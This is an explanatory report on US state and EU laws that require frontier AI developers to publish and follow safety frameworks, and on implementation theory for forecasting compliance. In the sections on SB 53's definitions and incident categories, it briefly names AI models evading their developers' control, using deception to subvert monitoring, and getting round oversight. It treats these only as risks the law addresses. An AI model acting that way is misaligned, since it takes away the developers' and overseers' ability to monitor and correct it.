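# Implementation of and Compliance with Laws on AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

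## What the frontier AI safety laws require, and what counts as complying

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, follow it, and report serious incidents to the government. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The European Union covers many of the same companies through its AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code of practice.

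These laws centre on a developer's safety framework, which the American statutes call a "frontier AI framework". This is a plan that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will look for in its models, what results would count as alarming, and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might commit to measuring, before release, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to adding safeguards or holding the model back if that help passes a stated level. The developer chooses the test, the level and the safeguards.

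Anyone can check online whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it. Scholars of regulation disagree about what makes companies do so. Some emphasize the wording of the statute and the political support behind it, others how company lawyers and officials come to interpret the law in practice, and others the companies' own motives. All three explanations depend on what the laws require.

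### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Major developers had made writing and publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice before the laws were passed, according to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The Legislature acted because it judged some developers' reporting too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further. The 2024 bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to put safety protocols and a full shutdown capability in place before training a covered model. It would also have required annual audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature passed the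 bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking for regulation based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report took a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers describe their own safety practices and the public and the government have some means of checking those descriptions. Its recommendations emphasized whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was intended to put the report into law. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, and said it relied on transparency to secure safety.

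The final version of SB 53 omits the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the audits and the penalties tied to computing cost. It also omits the power that earlier drafts gave the Attorney General to update the law's key definitions by rule. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends updates and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Its text contains no effective date, but the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026.

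### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers" and places its heavier duties only on "large frontier developers." A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

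Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy or ordinary product defects.

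**The framework.** A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The document must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
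- reviewing assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
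- managing risk from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The statute specifies which topics a developer's safety framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For example, a developer must explain its approach to third-party assessment, but the statute sets no minimum number of outside evaluators and no standard for their work.

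**Changes to the framework.** The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nothing in the act forbids a developer to weaken its framework, and a weaker version can be in effect for up to 30 days before the developer must publish it.

**Transparency reports.** Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document developers commonly release with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains this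 information.

**Internal use.** A company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, so California requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The summaries are not public.

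**Incidents.** Frontier developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
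- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has come to harm, and its wording leaves the developer a good deal to judge.

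**False statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company that breaks its framework and then publicly denies it could therefore be penalized for both the breach and the denial.

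**Redactions.** Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports a monthly update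 on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The cap is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest technology groups. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a month of skipped daily tests could be one breach or thirty. Smaller frontier developers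 also have duties to publish and report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

California's Office of Emergency Services must set up the reporting channels and review the incident reports that developers file. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an anonymised and aggregated annual summary of them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may also designate an equivalent or stricter federal standard that developers can meet to satisfy the incident rules.

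### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version would have banned the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new article drops the deployment ban and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%.

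New York's amended act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large frontier developers fund the office through pro rata assessments. To operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement with the office covering matters such as ownership and contact points. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

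Illinois's SB 315, which became law as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, an idea California had dropped. Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and must describe any material deviation from the act's framework and transparency requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

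Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its incident reporting and whistleblower provisions, but the framework and audit requirements don't apply until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models nationwide. Until January 2027, however, only SB 53 is in force.

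The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. One way to show that they have done so is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories gain more legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden than companies that prove compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

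That part, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more detailed than any of the state laws. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, describe how they will use those tiers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, justify that method, and include a safety margin for errors in their tests. They may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. By the time a model reaches the market, they must give the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report justifying that decision. The office can allow a short delay if it receives an interim version. At least once a year, signatories must also review whether they have followed their own framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

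The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Unlike California, which relies mainly on readers outside government, the Code relies mainly on one regulator that sees nearly everything.

Providers have had to comply with the AI Act's duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model, require mitigations, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. It says it will first use "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and turn to its formal powers only if dialogue falls short. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or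 €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same start date and ceiling.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
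| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish and follow; describe the approach to ten topics | Publish and follow; describe "in detail" the handling of the same topics | Publish and follow; same topics as California | State of the art; unredacted copy to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
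| Condition for release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report; hold a current disclosure statement | Publish a transparency report; hold a current disclosure statement | Determine that systemic risks are acceptable; report to the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
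| Outside checks | Describe any use of third parties | Describe any use of third parties | Annual independent audit | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | No provision in the act | Specific protections | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
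| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; new office for disclosure filings | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure filings | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Text | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Future of Life Institute |

The reporting deadlines run from different moments. California counts from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois count from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company there cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. The Code counts from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental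 rights, property or the environment.

### What counts as complying

Implementation is everything that agencies, courts and regulated companies do to put a law into effect after it is enacted. Examples include the Office of Emergency Services opening a reporting channel and a developer hiring someone to run its framework.

A company's compliance can be formal or substantive. Formal compliance means producing the document, report or notice that the law requires. Substantive compliance means behaving as the law, or the company's own published framework, requires. Both differ from the outcome, which is the effect on the danger.

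Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to block such help in any model that scores above a set level. The developer complies formally by posting the framework on time with all ten topics covered. It also complies substantively when, over the following year, its staff test every model and install the block on the one that scores too high before releasing it. But the developer could keep all these promises without reducing the risk if the test used textbook questions and missed the practical laboratory advice that makes the model dangerous, or if users learned to get round the block within a week.

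A company could also reduce the danger with excellent safeguards but break the law by publishing its framework late. The more familiar worry is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts policies and creates offices that look right but barely changes its conduct.

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized only at the first two levels, for a missing document or for departing from its framework. No clause makes it liable merely because its model turned out to be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, where it wrote that it intended to create transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The EU Code comes closer to regulating outcomes, since signatories may proceed only when risk is acceptable, but each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and has to justify them to the AI Office.

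The idea of holding a company to rules it wrote itself predates AI regulation. The criminologist John Braithwaite described it in 1982 as enforced self-regulation. In his scheme, each company writes rules to fit its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for strengthening. Unlike under a purely voluntary code, the state can punish the company for breaking its rules. This is attractive because a company knows its own processes better than any inspector does and can revise its rules faster than a legislature can revise a law.

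SB 53 is enforced self-regulation: each large frontier developer writes its own standard, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that drops a promised test may now be breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it would have been breaking a voluntary commitment.

California left out the approval step, however. The Attorney General could sue over a framework that omits one of the ten topics, but the act gives no official the power to reject one that covers them all weakly. A developer therefore takes on much more legal risk by promising eight weeks of outside testing for every model than by promising "appropriate" testing, because it can be fined for missing the precise commitment. New York's office may require developers to send in their frameworks, and the Illinois auditor will check whether a company has followed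 its own, but neither statute has anyone approve the contents in advance.

In the EU, penalties are less directly tied to whether a company follows its safety framework. The Commission can fine providers for infringing the AI Act or failing to comply with its requests, and providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A signatory that departs from its framework weakens its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish that the departure breached the Act before fining the company for it.

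## The view that the statute and its political setting decide compliance

The political scientist Paul Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, defines a "top-down" study of implementation as one that starts with a government decision, usually a statute, and examines how far officials and the people they regulate then acted on it. Scholars in this tradition think legislators have more control over compliance than critics believe. Legislators choose which agency enforces a law, how many other bodies can block it, what penalties apply and who may go to court. They also decide whether to keep funding and defending it. On this view, a prediction of how AI developers will behave under SB 53 should start with the text of the act and with its supporters and opponents in government.

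### The arithmetic of joint action

The tradition began with *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of an attempt by the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, to create jobs in Oakland, California. The results were disappointing. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later commentary on the case, quotes their verdict that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to what they had agreed, which Pressman and Wildavsky called "the complexity of joint action".

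They supported the point with arithmetic. Suppose a programme needs 70 independent agreements and fails if any one of them falls through. If each agreement has a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of getting all 70 is about 3%, and even 14 agreements are enough to bring the odds below even. A programme can therefore fail even when almost everyone involved is willing to help. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of *Implementation*, the authors found it incredible that federal programmes are ever implemented.

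The calculation is too pessimistic because it gives each agreement only one chance. Officials who fail to get an agreement can usually ask again. If each of the 70 agreements gets a second, independent try at 95%, its chance rises to 99.75% and the programme's to about 84%. Officials can also combine agreements into packages. Ten packages with a 95% chance each would give the programme about a 60% chance. Both remedies take time, which a legislature can save by requiring fewer agreements.

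SB 53 does well by this measure on publication, because a large frontier developer can post its framework without any agency's agreement. Penalizing a developer takes more steps. Someone has to notice the breach, the Attorney General has to investigate it and decide to sue, and a court has to find a violation. If breaches had an even chance of passing each of these four steps, about one in sixteen would end in a penalty.

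### Sabatier and Mazmanian's framework

Most early studies examined a single programme and reached similarly bleak conclusions. As more studies appeared, according to the political scientist Malcolm Goggin, failure came to seem less inevitable, and researchers started asking why officials had carried out one law so much better than another. In *The Conditions of Effective Implementation* (1979), Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian pointed to a few success stories, identified conditions that favour success, and suggested what legislators could do when some were missing.

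They developed the framework further in *Implementation of Public Policy* (1980) and in a 1983 book. CSUN's *Implementation Issues for Programs and Standards*, a university course page, lists the framework's 16 variables in three groups: how tractable the problem is, what the statute provides, and conditions outside the statute, most of them political.

**Tractability.** Some problems are easier to regulate than others, however well legislators draft the law. If there are reliable ways to measure and reduce the problem, officials can tell who is complying, and companies can't claim that compliance is impossible. One rule can fit all the regulated companies if they behave in similar ways. A small, well-defined group is easier to monitor, and companies have less reason to resist a law that requires little change.

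Clear and consistent objectives in a statute give officials a standard for judging results and a legal argument to use against a reluctant company, although Sabatier later called the emphasis on this condition a mistake. The statute also needs a sound causal theory. Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that "Policies imply theories" (quoted in Brynard 2005). A law rests on the assumption that if officials do one thing, a certain result will follow. That assumption has to be right, and officials need enough authority to act on it. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, pollution authorities were better at regulating car emissions than at reducing how far people drove. Mazmanian and Sabatier argued that this was because the authorities understood emissions better and had more control over them.

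Money pays for inspectors, analysts and lawyers. Veto points are points at which someone can stop a law from taking effect, and fewer of them should mean more compliance. California's coastal commissions, which control development along the state's shoreline, did better at protecting scenic views than at giving the public access to beaches. They had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but for beach access they needed the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies.

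Decision rules tell officials how to settle doubtful cases. For instance, requiring a company to prove its product safe advances a safety law's aims more than requiring the agency to prove the product dangerous. Legislators can also assign the law to an agency whose officials support it, or create a new agency. They can give outsiders a formal right to take part, so that the law's supporters can step in if officials lose interest. The Clean Air Act gave environmental groups the right to sue, and they used it often.

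**The political setting.** Support for a law can fade after it passes, and economic or technical change can make the problem look less urgent or the remedy more expensive. Public and media attention makes it embarrassing for officials to neglect the law. Groups that benefit from the law and companies that want to weaken it can lobby, sue and supply information if they have the resources. Legislators and chief executives, whom Sabatier and Mazmanian call "sovereigns", control the implementing agency's budget and powers. The skill and commitment of the agency's leaders affect how much it achieves with them.

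Sabatier and Mazmanian expected different variables to matter at different times. For the short run, they emphasized the strength of the statute, the commitment of officials, the resources of interested groups, and the presence of a "fixer", someone influential who intervenes when implementation stalls. Over longer periods, they thought the most important variables were probably changes in social and economic conditions and the ability of supportive groups to intervene effectively.

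### How the framework fared in practice

By Sabatier's count, researchers had applied the framework to 24 cases in ten policy areas by 1986, although the accompanying table has only 21 entries. The two most successful cases were the coastal commissions, at least in the short run, and Britain's Open University, which teaches adults remotely. They were also the two best designed, with reasonably consistent objectives, a good causal theory, relatively few veto points, sympathetic officials, adequate money, and access for supporters to most decisions.

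Support from the implementing agency was probably the most consistently important condition across the cases. In six of them, the people who wrote the law created a new agency, and in many others they deliberately chose a sympathetic existing one. They could do neither for the US federal programme of extra help for disadvantaged schoolchildren, and this seriously held it back. But early evaluations exposed the programme's defects, and its supporters used those evaluations to win a stronger law and build a larger constituency. Researchers who looked at the programme over about ten years judged it more favourably than those who had looked at only the first few years.

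The cases also suggested that laws don't always work best when they ask for little. In European higher education, Sabatier and a colleague, Ladislav Cerych, found that reforms had the best chance when, like the Open University, they had ambitious aims but limited effects on other universities. Very small reforms, such as a Swedish scheme for admitting adults to university, didn't inspire enough commitment for much to happen, and Germany's plan to reorganize its entire system provoked too much resistance.

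The coastal commissions also give the top-down school its best answer to scholars such as Michael Lipsky, who emphasize how much front-line officials reshape the laws they administer. Lawmakers can influence officials' attitudes as well as their instructions by deciding who appoints them. Most of the coastal officials were sympathetic to environmental protection, and the law's framers had divided the power of appointment between state and local governments in order to get such officials. A researcher who interviewed the officials might have missed this and concluded that their attitudes explained the results more than the law did.

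The 24 cases are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Sabatier warned readers to be sceptical of self-evaluation, but offered the partial reassurance that the framework's two creators had selected only seven of the cases. However, the table shows that one or both of them did the analysis in 14 of the 21 entries, including 11 that reinterpreted other people's research. Analysts who already know that a programme succeeded can easily judge its statute to be well designed. Nearly half the entries concern schools or universities, and none involves companies writing their own safety rules for a new technology.

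There are also far too many variables for the number of cases. If each of the 16 variables could only be favourable or unfavourable, they could combine in 65,536 ways. Sabatier and Mazmanian's shorter list of six conditions still allows 64 combinations, more than twice the number of cases. Favourable conditions tend to occur together, as they did at the Open University, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The cases support the general claim that design and political backing affect compliance, but they are of very little use for estimating, for example, how much a bigger budget would make up for a less sympathetic agency.

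### Rating SB 53

The framework can still be used to forecast compliance with SB 53. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess how laws of this kind would affect companies' risk management, so the ratings below rest mainly on the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). "Helps" means that the variable should make compliance more likely. The last column shows which ratings follow fairly directly from the text and which ones careful readers could dispute.

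| Variable | Rating | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Hinders | Developers must set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and the act supplies no test | Judgement |
| Diversity of behaviour | Mixed | The companies do similar work, but each writes its own framework | Judgement |
| Size of target group | Helps | Only developers above 10^26 operations, with the heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Text |
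| Change required | Helps | The findings describe published frameworks as an existing best practice | Judgement |
| Clear, consistent objectives | Mixed | Duties to publish and report are specific; the wider aim of safety depends on developers' "due care" | Judgement |
| Causal theory | Mixed | The act relies on disclosure and on penalties for broken promises, and sets no limit on risk | Judgement |
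| Money | Hinders | No funds or fees for the agencies that receive reports and enforce the act | Text |
| Veto points | Mixed | Duties apply without agency approval, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties | Text |
| Decision rules | Mixed | Incident deadlines are exact; "material" and "reasonable" are open to argument | Judgement |
| Sympathetic agency | Mixed | Existing agencies share the work, and the act creates no specialist regulator | Judgement |
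| Access for outsiders | Hinders | The public can report incidents but can't sue for penalties or obtain incident reports under the public records law | Text |
| Economic and technical conditions | Mixed | The state reviews key definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them | Judgement |
| Public and media attention | Unclear | Published frameworks and annual summaries give reporters material, which they may or may not use | Judgement |
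| Resources of affected groups | Mixed | Whistleblowers who win in court can recover legal fees; watchdog groups get no funding | Judgement |
| Support from legislators and executives | Helps | The act passed and was signed, but it gives way to federal law that preempts it | Judgement |
| Skill of officials | Unclear | The act requires no particular expertise of the officials who review reports | Judgement |

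The rating for money is among the best supported. The bill contained no appropriation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, told legislators that it could implement the bill only with extra funding. It wanted eight staff, at about $2 million a year. The governor later proposed $2.2 million and eight positions for the department in the 2026–27 budget, along with $618,000 and two positions for the Office of Emergency Services. In March, staff recommended that legislators defer a decision on both requests, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). A budget can fix this weakness without any change to the act, but a later budget can also remove the money.

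Outsiders have less power under SB 53 than environmental groups had under the Clean Air Act. An advocacy group that catches a developer breaking its framework can publicize the breach or write to the Attorney General, but it can't seek SB 53's penalties itself. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Employees are in a stronger position because they can sue over retaliation.

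How to rate the causal theory depends on the act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a theory that companies' disclosures and the government's checks on them give legislators better evidence for later policy. The act gives officials useful tools for this, including incident reports and penalties for false statements.

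The theory looks weaker if the aim is to prevent catastrophes directly, because the act doesn't require an independent audit or create a power to inspect a developer's models or records. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, which used different criteria, rated the act only "vague" on accountability and governance, citing the missing audit requirement and the lack of a dedicated regulator. A reader could reasonably change "mixed" to "helps" if they want evidence, or to "hinders" if they want safer models.

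How much the law requires developers to change is also open to dispute. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its demands were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. That should make compliance easy for a company that already published a framework and followed it, but one that had neglected its published framework would have to change a good deal. Sabatier's Swedish example also suggests that a law this modest could attract too little commitment from officials and supporters to achieve much.

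Agency support mattered consistently in the earlier cases, so the "mixed" rating for sympathetic agencies is especially important. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. SB 53 instead sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and had 1,914 positions in the governor's budget. The office also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, whose work is closer to AI. The act does not determine whether the office's leaders will treat AI as a priority, or whether the Attorney General will prefer these cases to other consumer protection work.

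There is little evidence about the officials' skill. One contributor to the Carnegie report, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge. It has struggled with another technical project, a new emergency call system that it expected to finish by 2022 and now plans to complete in 2030. But a different part of the office runs that project, so the delay may be weak evidence of how staff will handle AI incidents.

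Political support was strong when the act passed. The Senate approved an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 and the Assembly passed the final one by 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. The floor analysis lists 48 organisations in support, including labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. All eight listed opponents were business or trade associations. But a count of organisations doesn't measure the resource the framework treats as important, which is the money and staff each side will commit once the law is in force.

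These ratings lead to different forecasts for formal and substantive compliance. The act covers a few easily identified companies, asks them for documents that many already produced, and doesn't make them wait for an agency's approval. A top-down scholar would therefore expect them to publish their frameworks and file their reports. Whether they follow those frameworks when doing so is burdensome depends more on officials' ability to discover and punish breaches, and the act provides little money for this, no dedicated regulator and few powers for outsiders. On this view, a well-funded Attorney General who made frontier AI a priority could improve substantive compliance more than a more detailed list of topics that frameworks must cover.

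## The view that companies and officials settle a law's meaning in practice

Scholars of the "bottom-up" school think that decisions about how to apply a law do more than the statute to settle what it requires in practice. Even a well-funded Attorney General would have to decide whether a developer had broken its framework, and the developer's own staff would have answered that question first. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every "major" release. An engineer thinks the latest update is too small to qualify, a company lawyer agrees, and the model is released without the test. Nobody has openly defied SB 53, but the promise now covers less than most readers would have assumed.

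### The people who carry out a law

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about public employees who deal with citizens directly, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards can report an inmate for "silent insolence", and the guard decides what counts as a dirty look. Together, these small decisions make up what the agency does.

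More detailed rules don't necessarily reduce this discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones. Police officers couldn't make an arrest for every offence they saw, so they chose when to make one. Federal civil-rights officers had so many duties, and so few resources, that they could set their own priorities. Managers can't punish every departure from the rules because, as Lipsky put it, "If everything receives priority, nothing does." Detailed instructions are also hard to write for some work because the situations are too complicated to describe in advance.

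Under SB 53, the closest equivalents in government to Lipsky's welfare workers are the staff who read incident reports and the people who investigate developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The act covers only a few companies, so these officials won't have a welfare office's caseloads, but their work will still be complex because nobody can write out in advance how to test a model that doesn't exist yet. The comparison is looser for developers' own employees, who apply the law before any official does, because their employers, unlike a welfare office, stand to gain from launching a product early.

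Benny Hjern and his colleagues at the Science Center in Berlin turned the bottom-up view into a research method. Sabatier describes how, to study help for small businesses, they drew a random sample of firms in an area and asked each about its most serious problems, what it had done about them and whom it had contacted. They then followed those contacts to banks, local agencies and, eventually, national programmes. Hjern called the resulting network an "implementation structure". The group studied job training in Sweden the same way and concluded that success depended far more on the skills of particular people in local networks than on the efforts of central government.

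The method can also show that a law matters less than other factors. Kenneth Hanf studied pollution control in the Netherlands from the bottom up and found that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected companies' pollution programmes more than the government's pollution controls did. A researcher who had started with the pollution statute would probably have missed this.

*Going Interorganisational* (Hjern and Hull, 1984) made the theoretical argument that a parliament's intention is "but one factor" in what the many organisations carrying out a policy do together. A fallen tree can reasonably be treated as the result of a lumberjack's intention because the lumberjack controls the axe, but a parliament has no such control over these organisations. Hjern and Hull therefore wanted researchers to treat the formal division of responsibilities as a hypothesis. Their earlier article,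 *Implementation Research as Empirical Constitutionalism* (1982), called the proper subject of study the "living constitution".

Hjern and Hull borrowed the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that a state can legislate competently only in general principles, because it is too slow to keep up with specialised industries. On this view, organisations that know the details have to work out the rest, and Hjern and Hull proposed that the public is better served where such intermediaries are well established. In frontier AI, these might include outside evaluators and standards bodies. A study of SB 53 on these lines would start by asking the people who run dangerous-capability tests whom they call when a result worries them. It might find that large customers' demands or a rival's launch date affect testing more than the act does.

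However, the method depends heavily on what participants notice. A safety engineer may attribute a careful test to professional standards without knowing that the company's lawyers insisted on it because they feared a penalty. Sabatier thought the bottom-up approach worked best where many programmes overlap and none dominates, and the top-down approach worked best where a single programme dominates. Frontier AI falls between the two, because SB 53 is the only American law of its kind in force, but most of the companies it covers also answer to the European Commission.

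### Matland's model of ambiguity and conflict

The political scientist Richard Matland tried to reconcile the two schools in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995). According to Hill and Hupe's *Implementing Public Policy*, he noticed that top-down scholars tended to study fairly clear policies and bottom-up scholars more uncertain ones. Each school could therefore be right about its own cases. Matland proposed that the course of implementation depends on how ambiguous a policy's goals and methods are, and on how much conflict there is over it. By conflict he meant that two or more organisations see the policy as directly relevant to their interests and have incompatible views of it.

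| Kind of implementation | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the result | Matland's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Smallpox eradication |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Busing pupils to desegregate schools |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who takes part | Head Start, a US preschool programme |
| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | Community action agencies, which fought poverty locally |

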